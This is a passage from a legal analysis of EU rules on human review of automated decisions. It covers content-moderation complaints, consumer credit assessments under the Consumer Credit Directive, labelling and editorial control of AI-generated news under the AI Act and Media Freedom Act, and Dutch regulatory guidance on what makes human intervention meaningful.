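The report does not mention any change to the passage on moderators who draw strongly on a recommendation, but its list of changes is not exhaustive, so version 2.0 may still have changed it. The EDPB still seems to hold its broad view of Article 22. The summary of the final version still says that showing someone content through a recommender system may be a "decision" under that article, which DOT Europe and Bitkom had also disputed. The main concession seems to be that platforms can use the exception more easily.

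It is doubtful that the exception in Article 22(2)(b) applies, because it requires a law that authorises the automated decision, and the Digital Services Act does not clearly do so. Article 16(6) of the Act, to which the EDPB's report refers, requires platforms to disclose their use of automated means. This duty presupposes that platforms may use such means but does not authorise them to. The case for the exception is weakest when a platform removes a lawful post under its own terms, because the grounds for removal then come from a contract rather than EU law.

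The law must also give the user the safeguards that the Court listed in *SCHUFA*, including human intervention. Article 16(6) contains none of them. Article 20 can supply them all, but only if a person considers the user's complaint. If the network could let software decide complaints while a team leader checked a sample, the user would never obtain human intervention, and the exception would not apply. This is another reason to read Article 20(6) as requiring a person to consider each complaint.

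Small platforms cannot rely on Article 20 in this way because it does not bind them. If a small forum's software permanently bans a member who finds most of his customers there, the forum would have to rely on a different exception or voluntarily offer a similar complaint procedure. It is unclear whether a voluntary procedure would count, since Article 22(2)(b) requires the law itself to lay down the measures.

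### What the public figures measure

The Act requires online platforms, apart from small ones, to send their statements of reasons to a public database run by the European Commission. They must also report at least once a year how many complaints they received, how long they typically took to decide them and how many decisions they reversed. These reports include possible error rates for their automated tools.

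The share of automated decisions in the database depends on how each platform describes its own work. If a moderator spends two seconds confirming a removal proposed by the software, the platform may record that a person took part, even though the removal would count as solely automated under the EDPB's draft. The database can therefore understate the share of decisions that are solely automated under Article 22.

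Reversals are even harder to interpret. Suppose that the network wrongly removes 100,000 posts, 2,000 of the users complain, and reviewers restore all 2,000 posts. The complaint procedure has worked for everyone who used it, but 98,000 lawful posts remain offline. If the network reverses very few decisions, its software may be accurate, or its reviewers may just follow the software.

The independent dispute settlement bodies offer a partial check on platforms' human review. They must report the number and outcomes of their cases to the Digital Services Coordinator each year, and the coordinator must report every two years on how well they work. People who take a dispute that far are not typical users, so the outcomes cannot show how often the software is wrong. But if these bodies regularly disagree with decisions that a platform's reviewers have upheld, the coordinator has a good reason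 to ask what those reviewers looked at.

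## Human intervention in consumer credit decisions

The GDPR uses the phrase "human intervention" without defining it. The closest thing to a definition in EU law is Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, which lists what a borrower can demand when a lender uses automated processing to assess her.

### From application to decision

*Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) requires lenders to examine an applicant's income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and to verify them appropriately. They may not use health data, other sensitive data or anything from social networks. Many lenders also buy a score from a credit agency. According to PwC Legal's *Financial Services*, SCHUFA's new score uses 12 factors instead of about 250. The 12 include payment history, credit enquiries and the consumer's age.

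The lender's software typically combines this information into its own score and compares it with a cut-off. The result can be a yes, a no or a message that the application needs closer examination, according to CNIL's *Recommandation concernant l'évaluation de la solvabilité* (2026), which offers French lenders non-binding guidance.

A person can take part in this process at several points. An employee might check the payslips before the software runs, decide doubtful applications, approve each refusal before it goes out, or reconsider a refusal when the applicant objects. But the person the applicant meets may be unable to help. If she applies through a credit broker, the French authority wants the broker's staff to see only whether the lender has accepted her immediately. This protects her privacy, but it also prevents the broker from telling her why the lender refused.

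### A trigger wider than "solely"

Article 18(8) applies whenever the creditworthiness assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data", so a lender cannot avoid it by having an employee make the final decision. The borrower also does not have to show that the employee drew strongly on the score, although she might have to under the GDPR after *SCHUFA*.

Taken literally, "involves" covers almost every loan, since even an employee who reads scanned payslips on a computer is using automated processing in the GDPR's sense. The rest of the provision suggests a narrower meaning. The lender must explain the "logic and risks" of the processing, a duty that makes little sense for opening a scanned document but fits a program that sorts the applicant's bank transactions into categories and estimates her spare income, even if the program never proposes a decision.

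The software doesn't have to be artificial intelligence either. In the preamble, the European Union justifies the right by noting that the AI Act was to classify credit scoring as high-risk, but the article itself covers any automated processing. A borrower can therefore ask for human intervention without having to argue that the software is an "AI system" under the AI Act, however supervisors interpret that term. Arnal (2025), in *Unfit for purpose?*, a study from a Brussels research institute, finds the Act's definition ambiguous and warns that it could lead to overregulation of well-established statistical models.

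A consumer can request human intervention even if the bank approved her application, because Article 18(8) of the EU's Consumer Credit Directive does not require a refusal. It is less clear whether she can use this right to challenge a high interest rate. The preamble describes a review of the decision "on whether to grant credit", which suggests that the review does not cover the rate. Article 13 requires lenders to tell consumers when automated processing has personalised an offer, but it does not give them a right to discuss the offer with a person.

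The directive covers most consumer loans up to EUR 100,000, including very small ones and many "buy now, pay later" schemes. It excludes mortgages and continuing services that customers pay for in instalments. An ordinary phone contract, like the EUR 10 one in the Austrian case, would therefore normally fall outside it. If software refuses someone such a contract, that person can rely only on the GDPR.

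### What human intervention consists of

Under Article 18(8) of the directive, human intervention consists of the rights to obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, to express a view to the lender, and to request a review of the assessment and the decision. The directive uses the term for this whole procedure, while the GDPR lists human intervention alongside the rights to express a view and contest the decision.

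This difference creates a possible loophole. A lender could generate the explanation automatically, collect the borrower's view through a web form and rerun the software as the "review", then say it had provided each item on the list. That reading would make the word "human" redundant. Article 18(9) also refers to a "right to human assessment", so the better view is that a person must at least conduct the review.

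The borrower seems to have a right to obtain a review, not just to request one, because the opening words of the provision entitle her to "request and obtain" human intervention, which includes the review. Another argument for lenders is that the provision lets her "request and obtain" an explanation but only "request" a review. However, it would be strange if the lender could ignore her request.

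Article 18(8) is incomplete as a definition because it specifies what the borrower can ask for but hardly anything about the reviewer. The directive has separate rules on staff knowledge and competence, but this provision does not require the reviewer to have the authority to reverse the refusal, to be independent of whoever made it, or to answer within a set time. It also doesn't expressly require reasons for a second refusal. The borrower may still be able to get them if the reviewer used a score in the new assessment, because that assessment then also "involves" automated processing and she can ask for an explanation of it.

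The definition does not formally apply to Article 22 of the GDPR, since the directive does not affect that regulation, but a data protection authority could still use it as a guide. If the EU treats an explanation and a new assessment as part of human intervention in lending, a bank would struggle to argue that checking the software without explaining anything to the consumer is enough under the GDPR.

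Article 18(8) requires the lender to inform the borrower of her right to human assessment if the creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing. When the lender refuses her credit, Article 18(9) requires it to mention that right again, along with the procedure for contesting the decision, but only if the assessment "is based on" automated processing. Because "is based on" is narrower than "involves", a bank whose employee gave the score little weight might leave this information out of the refusal letter. The borrower's only notice might then be in an earlier document that she has forgotten.

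### The limits on the reviewer

Under Article 18(6), the lender may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay. A reviewer who sympathises with the applicant must therefore change the assessment before approving the loan, for example by adding a second income that the software missed. Even then, the lender may refuse, because the preamble preserves its freedom of contract after a positive assessment and states that a review need not lead to credit.

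Under the directive, a bank has more to lose from wrongly approving a loan than from wrongly refusing one. If the reviewer overestimates what an honest borrower can afford, Article 18(7) prevents the bank from later cancelling the loan because of the faulty assessment, whereas if she wrongly confirms a refusal, the bank loses only a customer. A cautious reviewer will therefore tend to confirm the software's refusals, even without any bias towards trusting computers.

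This is partly intentional, because the assessment is supposed to protect consumers from debts they cannot repay. Consumer groups do not always want easier lending. The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv (2025), complained that the wording of the German draft law would make protection against over-indebtedness ineffective for small loans. For some applicants, human intervention should result in a careful refusal.

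Article 18(11) does help an applicant with a poor agency score, because it prohibits the lender from basing the assessment exclusively on her credit history. This resembles the French rule of 1978 against relying on a profile as the sole basis, and it limits what the lender may use rather than who must decide. A bank that followed a score drawn only from past loans and payments could breach it even if an employee approved every refusal. Article 18(9) expressly deals with applications that end in rejection, so the bank would have a weak argument if it replied that Article 18 regulates assessments made before it concludes a contract and that it screened her out before making one.

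### National laws since November 2026

Lenders had to follow the national laws from 20 November 2026, a year after the deadline for member states to adopt them. Several member states finished legislating during that year.

France transposed the directive on time, through an ordinance the government adopted on 3 September 2025. The Sénat's *Projet de loi ratifiant l'ordonnance n° 2025-880 du 3 septembre 2025* (2025) records that the government asked parliament to ratify it that December. The new rules on automated assessments are in Article L. 312-16 of the Consumer Code. According to CNIL, lenders should tell applicants as soon as they receive an application that they can request a re-examination if it is rejected. CNIL adds that applicants must be able to comment on their own finances, and that lenders can arrange an interview for this, remotely if they have no branches. The directive does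 not require an interview, but holding one would make it harder for a lender to pass off a second run of the software as a review.

Germany missed the deadline for transposing the directive. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2025), reached parliament less than two months before the deadline, and the law was published in May 2026. *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) amends sections 505a and 505b of the Civil Code, which govern the creditworthiness assessment. Lenders must now assess applicants thoroughly, tell them of a refusal without delay and refer them to debt advice where appropriate. These two sections do not contain the right to human intervention, so borrowers have to look for it elsewhere in German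 law.

Germany also used an option to exempt certain deferred debit cards, on which the customer repays the whole balance within 40 days without interest. Austria's draft law contains the same exemption, according to a summary from the Austrian Parliament, and adds new information rights and a right to human intervention. If software refuses someone such a card in a state that uses this option, they must rely on the GDPR, while someone refused an ordinary credit card with instalments can use the national version of Article 18(8).

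In Luxembourg, a July 2026 document from the Chambre des Députés (2026) still described the new law as a bill, eight months after the deadline for adopting it.

It is uncertain whether national parliaments may add details missing from Article 18(8), such as a deadline for the review. The directive bans diverging national rules only on points that it harmonises. A two-week deadline could be read as diverging from Article 18(8) or as regulating a point that the article leaves open. The second reading seems better, because a deadline does not change what the borrower is entitled to, and without one a bank could delay its answer until she no longer needs the loan.

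### Reaching a person instead of a chatbot

A separate law, Directive (EU) 2023/2673, covers financial services sold at a distance. It has applied since 19 June 2026, according to *Distance Marketing*, a briefing from the Irish law firm Arthur Cox. The European Parliament's summary explains that if the seller uses online tools such as chatbots or automated advice, consumers can ask to speak to a person before they sign, to understand how the contract would affect their finances. Lexgo's *Financial services contracts concluded at a distance* adds that the right also applies after the contract is concluded where this is justified.

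This directive uses the same term, "human intervention", for a much smaller task. The person has to explain a product but needs no power to change a decision. A lender could therefore employ staff to answer questions about its loans without having anyone who can reconsider a refusal. The right may matter little for ordinary loans because, as Arthur Cox notes, sector laws with their own rules on explanations take precedence, and the Consumer Credit Directive has such rules.

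### What the lender must explain

An applicant who doesn't know why the software refused her can hardly tell a reviewer what it got wrong. CK, the Austrian phone customer, spent years seeking an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) recounts that an Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the credit agency had not explained its automated decision properly. The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna refused to enforce it, saying the agency had already done enough, even though the agency had provided no further information since the ruling.

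CK also had reason to doubt what the agency had told her. The agency claimed to have given certain social and demographic data equal weight, but it had also reported that her credit standing was very good, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

CK went to the Vienna administrative court, which appointed an expert. The expert wanted the agency to disclose the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same method in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check whether the explanation was true.

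In February 2025 the Court took a different approach, holding that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The agency must explain its procedure so that CK can understand which of her data it used. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed with different data. For example, a bank could tell an applicant that it would have approved her loan if her monthly income had been EUR 300 higher.

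A simple explanation is more useful to most applicants than a formula. The woman with the unrecorded second income would know which payslip to send. But it does not fully answer the Vienna court's concern, because the applicant usually cannot tell whether the explanation is accurate. The Court required the agency to explain why the assessment that led to CK's refusal differed from the result it had given her, but she could demand this only because the contradiction was obvious. Someone who receives a false but plausible explanation would need an authority to inspect the system.

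As a partial solution, CNIL suggests that a lender could offer a calculator that shows applicants how the result changes when they change their income and expenses. The lender should also tell people who request their data what score they received, with enough context to understand it, such as the score needed to obtain the loan. Lenders may fear that applicants will use the calculator to work out what to lie about, but the risk seems manageable because lenders must verify the information anyway.

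When an agency submits a claimed trade secret to the supervisory authority or court, that body weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The Court also held that the GDPR precludes national laws that decide the outcome of this weighing in advance, such as an Austrian provision that generally denied people access where it would endanger a business secret.

The judgment concerns Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which requires an explanation from the controller, in this case the agency. Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive requires one from the lender. A bank that buys a score must therefore be able to explain the score's role to the borrower, even if only the agency knows how the score works. In practice the bank will need a contract requiring the agency to supply that explanation. This would close much of the gap that worried the Wiesbaden court in *SCHUFA*, at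 least for loans.

### Fines for unexplained refusals

In September 2025 the Hamburg data protection authority announced that it had fined an unnamed financial company EUR 492,000 for failing to explain automated credit refusals adequately. According to the authority's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (HmbBfDI, 2025), the company's software had rejected credit card applications from several customers with good credit standing, who then asked for the reasons. The company accepted the fine, which the authority had reduced considerably because the company cooperated and improved its procedures.

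The Berlin authority had dealt with a similar case in May 2023. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker lists a EUR 300,000 fine against Deutsche Kreditbank, whose software had refused a credit card to a customer with a high income and a good credit history.

Both cases began with automated refusals that looked wrong to the people concerned, but the Hamburg authority penalised the company for its answers to customers, not for automating the decision. Inadequate answers are relatively easy to prove because an authority can read the letters, whereas it would need much more evidence to show that a reviewer had no influence. The customers' good credit standing also made them likely to persist, while an applicant with a mediocre record may assume that the refusal was correct and never ask why.

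### The legal basis for automated credit decisions

A lender that lets software decide alone still needs one of the GDPR's exceptions. Arnal argues that consent and contractual necessity are difficult to rely on for credit scoring, and proposes a legal basis specific to the sector. Consent must be freely given, and an applicant who cannot get a loan without consenting has little choice. A bank could offer her a decision by an employee instead, but a bank that can do this will find it harder to argue that automation is necessary for the contract.

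CNIL believes that French law now provides the basis Arnal wants, because lenders that comply with Article L. 312-16 of the Consumer Code can rely on Article 22(2)(b) of the GDPR, the exception for decisions that a law authorises. For mortgages, which the new rules do not cover, CNIL still points to contractual necessity, which the lender must be able to demonstrate. A bank that uses the same software for car loans and mortgages could therefore need a different justification for each.

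The authority's view has some support. Under *SCHUFA*, an authorising law must include at least the three rights in Article 22(3) of the GDPR, and Article 18(8) requires national law to provide similar ones. But the Court also expected such a law to require appropriate statistical procedures and measures against errors and discrimination, which Article 18(8) does not mention. It is also uncertain whether the French law authorises automated decisions at all. Like the Digital Services Act's disclosure rule, Article 18(8) presupposes automated processing without expressly permitting it, and the directive's preamble describes the borrower's right as "without prejudice" to the GDPR. If the French provision only repeats Article 18(8), a court could well conclude that it adds a safeguard but leaves the ban in force. A legislature that wants to permit automated lending decisions could remove the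 doubt by saying so explicitly.

Even an explicit sentence would have to cover credit agencies as well as lenders. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes a case in which the Austrian data protection authority examined both a credit agency and a company that used its score. Unsere Wasserkraft, an electricity supplier, automatically accepted or rejected customers using a score from the agency KSV1870. The authority accepted that the supplier's decision was necessary for a contract, but reprimanded the company for poor transparency. It found no exception for KSV1870, because the agency had no contract with the customer, no consent and no legal authorisation. It prohibited the agency from calculating scores about the customer for automated decisions unless she consents. A company may therefore be allowed to automate its decision but be unable to obtain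 the score it depends on.

A sector-specific basis would give lenders and agencies more certainty, but it would also remove one of their reasons to employ people to make decisions. EDRi warned that the Commission's plans for Article 22 could make automated decisions the default, and the same concern applies here. The case for such a basis is therefore much stronger if the law also sets a deadline for the reviewer and gives them the authority to reverse a refusal, neither of which is in Article 18(8).

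When a lender avoids the ban by having employees decide, CNIL recommends that the lender document why human involvement is significant in granting or refusing each application. The documentation can cover how intelligible the software is, how the lender organises the decision, and the employee's position.

### Banking supervision and the AI Act

Banks must also combine the AI Act's requirements with the rules their financial supervisors already enforce. The European Banking Authority, which develops common standards for those supervisors, compared the two in November 2025, focusing on credit scoring. It found no significant contradictions between the AI Act and EU banking and payments law, and no immediate need for new guidelines, although it expected combining them to take some effort.

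That is reassuring about a bank's internal controls, which banking law already regulates in detail, but it reveals less about the borrower's position. Banking supervisors mainly want to know whether the bank's models predict losses and whether somebody is responsible for those models. A bank can satisfy supervisors by having a committee review the model every quarter, even if an applicant who asks for a person to look at her refusal waits for weeks.

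Arnal is more worried about conflicts, but mainly between the AI Act and the GDPR, and calls for practical coordination between the authorities that enforce them. CNIL's guidance shows why this coordination is necessary. In it, CNIL warns lenders that their scoring tools may be high-risk under the AI Act, but leaves the interpretation of that Act entirely to the competent market surveillance authority.

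## Human review and editorial control in media law

If a machine-written newspaper article wrongly reports that the police arrested a footballer, he can complain to the newspaper or sue it. EU media law does not entitle him to have a person check the article, whereas a borrower who is refused a loan can ask for a person to review the decision. An editor checks such articles to ensure that someone is accountable for what the newspaper publishes.

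The European Media Freedom Act defines editorial responsibility as "the exercise of effective control" over the selection and organisation of programmes or press publications. A publisher can exercise such control without reading every sentence, as newspaper publishers did long before they used AI.

Two EU laws now reward human involvement in AI-generated journalism. Under the Media Freedom Act, human involvement helps a news organisation qualify for protection on very large platforms, and under the AI Act it can exempt the organisation from labelling certain text. Neither law forbids a newspaper from publishing an AI-generated article that nobody has read, but the newspaper may have to label it and may lose the protection.

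### The declaration to very large platforms

Article 18(1) of the Media Freedom Act requires very large platforms to let media providers submit a declaration about themselves. A newspaper declares, among other things, that it is editorially independent of governments and political parties, and that it answers to a regulator or follows a recognised system of self-regulation, such as a press council. Under point (e), it also declares that it subjects any AI-generated content it provides to human review or editorial control.

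Under the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the implementation of the declaration functionality* (2026), the declaration form should be a tick-box questionnaire with a test that keeps bots from completing it. A newspaper may add evidence, such as which members of staff review AI-generated content, but the platform should not reject a declaration for lacking it. The platform then publishes the declaration so that outsiders can look for false ones. The guidelines define neither human review nor editorial control, so a newspaper that ticks the box for point (e) has to decide for itself what it is promising.

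In return, the newspaper gets advance notice, with reasons and 24 hours to reply, as the European Commission's *Guidelines under Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act (EMFA)* (2026) describe. An ordinary user may receive the reasons only when the removal takes effect. Advance notice matters for news because a report on an election may be worthless by the time a complaint succeeds.

The protection is still modest. ALIA, Luxembourg's media regulator, stresses in *European Media Freedom Act* that Article 18 does not prevent removal. EMMA and ENPA, the European magazine and newspaper publishers' associations, regret that the platform keeps the final decision. Platforms also do not have to give advance notice when they act to meet certain other legal obligations, as Breton (2024) told the European Parliament in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*.

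The Media Board (2026), in which the national regulators meet, welcomed the guidelines as an important step forward for editorial content that complies with professional standards. In *Commission guides Big Tech through EMFA* (2026), the European Broadcasting Union, which represents public broadcasters, called them a useful clarification of the platforms' duties. But according to Digital Watch's *EMFA guidance sets expectations for Big Tech media protections*, it also warned that major platforms were still delaying compliance six months after Article 18 began to apply.

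### Live scores and weather updates

Publishers were more worried about point (e). When the Commission consulted on the guidelines, EMMA and ENPA argued that an online newspaper should not lose its protection because it includes AI-generated weather updates, stock prices or live sports results. They wanted the guidelines to distinguish such a newspaper from "pure AI media", sites without human oversight that often copy or impersonate real publications.

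The final guidelines contain no exception for such features. They extend the protection to AI-generated content if the provider subjects "such content" to human review or editorial control. This wording could mean that only the unreviewed content loses protection. However, a platform may invalidate a whole declaration if the provider no longer fulfils one of its elements. On a strict reading, a newspaper could therefore lose protection for its investigative reporting because it published an unreviewed AI-generated weather forecast.

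That would be a disproportionate result, and the publishers have a good practical argument, because nobody can approve a live score each time it changes. An editor who chooses the data supplier, checks the feed and can switch it off arguably exercises editorial control over it. Many tickers may also display figures from a database without using an AI system. The argument is weaker for full articles, which an editor can review before publication. The Media Freedom Act requires the Commission to evaluate the regulation by 8 August 2028, which would be an opportunity to clarify the point.

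### Text that needs no label

Under Article 50(4) of the AI Act, a deployer that publishes text to inform the public on matters of public interest must tell readers if AI has generated or manipulated it. This disclosure is not required if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The deployer is normally the newspaper company, not the journalist who used the software, so the company would pay any fine.

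This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The amendments that postponed the rules on high-risk systems did not delay it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a newspaper need not label articles it published before that date, but the duty does apply to an article it generated in July and published in September.

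The Commission approved the content of these guidelines less than two weeks before the duty began. Under the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the guidelines would apply only once formally adopted, after all the translations were ready. The web page for the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated in November, describes them as adopted.

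The exception covers only text. A broadcaster that shows a deepfake, such as a realistic AI-generated video of a politician, must disclose it even if its editor-in-chief has reviewed the whole video. Broadcasters objected in June 2026 that the Commission's draft defined deepfakes too broadly. In the EBU's *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations* (2026), they warned that audiences would stop noticing labels if they appeared everywhere, and asked the Commission to take existing editorial standards into account. Their point about audiences is plausible for text too, and helps explain why the legislature exempted articles that an editor has checked.

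### What counts as review or control

The European Commission defines human review as "the deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. The reviewer must at least check the facts. Correcting the grammar or having another AI system review the text is not enough.

Editorial control means that a responsible editorial entity, such as an editor-in-chief, has the authority to approve, change or reject the substance of the text and uses it in practice. An editorial policy or cursory approval is not enough. The Commission's requirement is therefore much the same as that of the data protection authorities, which do not count rubber-stamping as human involvement, although here the person protects readers from errors rather than an applicant from a wrong decision.

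The exception no longer applies if AI makes substantive changes after the editor signs off. For example, if an editor approves a match report at the final whistle and AI rewrites two paragraphs when the league credits a goal to a different player, the newspaper must label the report or have someone review it again.

Editorial responsibility is a separate condition, which the publishing company can meet by holding ultimate legal responsibility for the text. The Commission wants the contact details of the responsible person or company to be easy to find. According to *Who has to say it was AI?*, a paper in Journalism Research on a study of European newsrooms, the law itself does not appear to require outlets to name their responsible editor. Article 50(4) requires only that somebody hold the responsibility, so a newspaper that omitted the name would be ignoring the Commission's guidelines but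 probably not breaking the law.

The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which accompanies Article 50, requires less record-keeping. Media providers that already follow editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories, such as a company that publishes its own sustainability reports, must have a pre-publication review policy, identify who is responsible and describe the staff and measures they use, but they need not document each review. According to CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements*, the Commission and the European AI Board, in which the member states meet, have recognised the code as an appropriate way to show compliance.

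There is a good reason not to demand detailed records from journalists, since an authority that inspected drafts and editing logs might identify their sources. But without such records, a false claim of review is hard to disprove. In Amsterdam, Uber lost three drivers' cases because it could not show what its reviewers had done. A newspaper might follow the code fully and still have no more evidence than Uber had of how it reviewed an individual article.

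Relying on existing procedures carries another risk. A newspaper may approve an experienced reporter's article after a quick read because the reporter has already checked the facts. If software wrote the article, the same quick read may be the only check, and the procedure would no longer include the fact-checking that the Commission treats as a minimum.

### Two hundred match reports

Suppose a newspaper's software turns football data into 200 match reports a day. Before publication, an editor checks ten at random against the data and corrects any mistakes. The software publishes the other 190 without anyone reading them.

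The ten sampled reports have undergone human review if the editor knows enough about football to notice errors. The other 190 have not, because nobody examined their substance. The newspaper could argue that sampling is "a process of human review or editorial control", which is all Article 50(4) requires. The Commission's guidelines do not address sampling. However, Article 50(4) requires the content itself to have undergone the process, and an unread report has received little or no review.

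The newspaper has a better case for editorial control. The editor chose which leagues to cover, approved the templates and can stop all 200 reports if the sample looks bad. This resembles the control over selection and organisation that the Media Freedom Act includes in its definition of editorial responsibility. But the Commission expects control over the substance of a text, "exercised in practice". The editor has the authority to change each of the 190 reports outside the sample but never uses it. Under the Commission's definition, those reports have therefore probably had neither human review nor editorial control, although a court could take a more generous view.

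The newspaper still holds editorial responsibility for all 200 reports. If an unread report defames a referee, the newspaper cannot excuse itself by saying the report was not in the sample. But editorial responsibility alone does not meet the AI Act's conditions.

Sampling is also a poor substitute for review. If ten of the 200 reports contain a serious mistake, a random sample of ten will miss all of them about 59% of the time, and on average the editor will find only one mistake every two days. Sampling is much better at finding a fault that affects every report, such as software that swaps the home and away teams. An editor who relies on sampling is overseeing a system, as an analyst might oversee a bank's scoring software, but is not checking the content of each article.

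Whether the unread reports need a label depends on their subject. The Commission's list of matters of public interest includes politics, public security, public health and cultural developments that may be the subject of public debate, but it does not name sport. A report of a goalless draw between two village teams hardly merits public debate, but a report that police cleared a stand after racist abuse probably does. The newspaper could have the software send the editor any report that mentions police, serious injuries or discrimination. This would be a sensible use of her time, but if the software missed such a report, the newspaper would publish it unreviewed and unlabelled.

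The newspaper could read every report, but at three minutes each, 200 reports would take ten hours a day. It may prefer to label them all as machine-written, which would satisfy Article 50(4) whatever their subject.

Labelling the reports would not solve the problem under the Media Freedom Act, because point (e) of the declaration covers all AI-generated content, whether or not it concerns the public interest, and does not offer labelling as an alternative. If 190 unread reports a day have undergone neither review nor control, the newspaper's declaration is untrue even if it labels them. The newspaper could still argue that sampling amounts to editorial control under that Act, because the Commission's stricter definition comes from the guidelines on Article 50. The Commission issued its guidelines on the declaration "without prejudice" to those rules and did not adopt a common definition.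 But a court would probably be reluctant to give the same phrase, "human review or editorial control", two different meanings.

### Who judges the newsroom

Under both laws, the newspaper first judges its own practice, by ticking the box or leaving off the label. Different bodies can then disagree with its judgment.

The platform may then accept the declaration, reject it or later invalidate it. If a fact-checking organisation reports that nobody reads most of the match reports, the platform should ask the media regulator or press council to confirm this. If the platform itself becomes suspicious, the guidelines contain no clear instruction to ask anyone, because their consultation procedure for "reasonable doubt" covers only whether the newspaper is subject to a regulator or a recognised system of self-regulation. The platform must give reasons for rejecting or invalidating a declaration,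 and the newspaper can challenge that decision. Even so, it is odd that a law meant to limit platforms' power over the press lets them assess how a newsroom edits its articles.

EMMA and ENPA opposed letting fact-checkers help decide which publications qualify, arguing that judging a publication's content in this procedure would interfere with press freedom. This objection is serious when a critic dislikes a newspaper's coverage. It is less convincing for point (e), because whether anyone read the 190 reports concerns the newsroom's working methods, not the quality of its journalism. If nobody may check, a site that publishes only unread machine text can make the same declaration as a newspaper that reviews everything.

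The national market surveillance authority usually decides cases about the label. It can act on its own initiative or on a complaint, for example from a reader. It can impose a fine of up to EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for a small or medium-sized company. The authority may have little experience of journalism. The newspaper can rely on professional standards to demonstrate compliance, so a press council's view of sampling could influence the decision even though the council does not decide the case.

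Outsiders will find it difficult to bring such a case. Journalism Research points out that an unlabelled article may have been written by a person, may fall outside Article 50(4) or may qualify for the exception. Its researchers are starting with outlets in Hungary, Romania and Germany, and plan to compare what these outlets publish about their use of AI with what their newsrooms report in surveys and interviews. They do not try to detect AI-written text, because they consider the available methods unreliable, and they do not judge whether any outlet complies.

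## What a reviewer needs, and what experiments show reviewers do

A bank employee who approves refusals, a moderator who answers complaints and an editor who checks match reports all have to notice when software is wrong, often after it has been right many times in a row. The laws that rely on these people contain little about how employers should organise their work.

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gave the most detailed official account of what a reviewer needs in its guidance on meaningful human intervention, published on 23 July 2025. The 2018 GDPR guidelines had already required a reviewer with the authority and competence to change a decision. The Dutch guidance covers what an organisation has to arrange so that the reviewer can use that authority and competence.

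### The draft and the final text

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (March 2025) has four parts: the person, technology and design, process, and governance. Each part contains examples and questions for the organisation, such as how many assessments a reviewer makes each day. The draft mainly concerns human involvement that keeps a decision outside the GDPR ban, but the authority considers the same points relevant when somebody asks for a review afterwards.

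Public bodies, companies, trade associations, foundations and academics commented. The authority's summary of their responses, the *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), records that several wanted a clearer explanation of what counts as a "decision" and when one significantly affects a person. Several also asked about the document's legal status.

The final version keeps the four parts but does not define those two terms, according to the authority's press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). The authority planned separate work on significant effects. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) lists adequate AI literacy among the final text's expectations for reviewers. This addition seems to reflect the consultation, since the draft did not use the term and several respondents had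 asked the authority to address AI literacy.

The authority presents the guidance as practical help and expressly says in the draft that it is not a checklist, so Digital Policy Alert's claim that it "mandates" clear interfaces is too strong. Still, an inspector who wanted to know whether a bank's reviewers had any influence would probably ask much the same questions as those in the guidance.

### What the person can add

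The draft's first part covers what a person can contribute that software cannot. Software might flag a payment as fraud because somebody misplaced a comma, or treat an empty address field as suspicious when the person has a protected address. In another example, an algorithm marks a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, but the reviewer sees that he had a dentist's appointment. The authority warns that a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers have no room to decide whether such facts matter.

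The software and the reviewer may also use different criteria. In a delivery company's complaints department, the software uses the customer's rating to select complaints for investigation. The reviewer judges whether the complaint is specific and serious, since a vague one may be an attempt to harass the courier.

The authority notes that further investigation can itself significantly affect a person. For example, a reviewer who phones an applicant about a gap in her records may distress her. The authority wants training to cover when such a call is useful and what the alternatives are.

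The authority admits that its question about what makes intervention human has perhaps the least clear answer. It uses the word "discretion" for qualities such as empathy, experience and moral judgement, which are hard to defend against a numerical score. If software gives a job applicant 9 for leadership based on her cover letter, an interviewer who found her unconvincing may begin to doubt his own impression because he cannot express it as precisely.

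An employer can also direct reviewers to use their discretion against the person it is supposed to protect. In the draft's insurance example, a company that assesses claims for insurers tells its software designers and reviewers not to decide for the policyholder too often. These reviewers may have time, training and formal authority, but they use them to benefit the insurer.

Competence means knowing how to make the decision and roughly how the algorithm reaches its result. If no one person has both kinds of knowledge, as may happen in medicine, the authority suggests a team. Some respondents went further than the draft and argued that meaningful intervention is impossible if nobody can explain the algorithm in understandable terms. EDRi made a similar argument about recommender systems.

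### The screen

Under technology and design, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens discusses how a display can influence a decision before the reviewer has thought about it. A red risk score suggests guilt. A reviewer learns almost nothing from a score of 0.5 unless she knows what it is based on and how it compares with other scores. The draft gives the example of the American warship that shot down an Iranian passenger aircraft in 1988. The ship's crew had to work out the aircraft's movements by comparing figures and doing sums on scrap paper.

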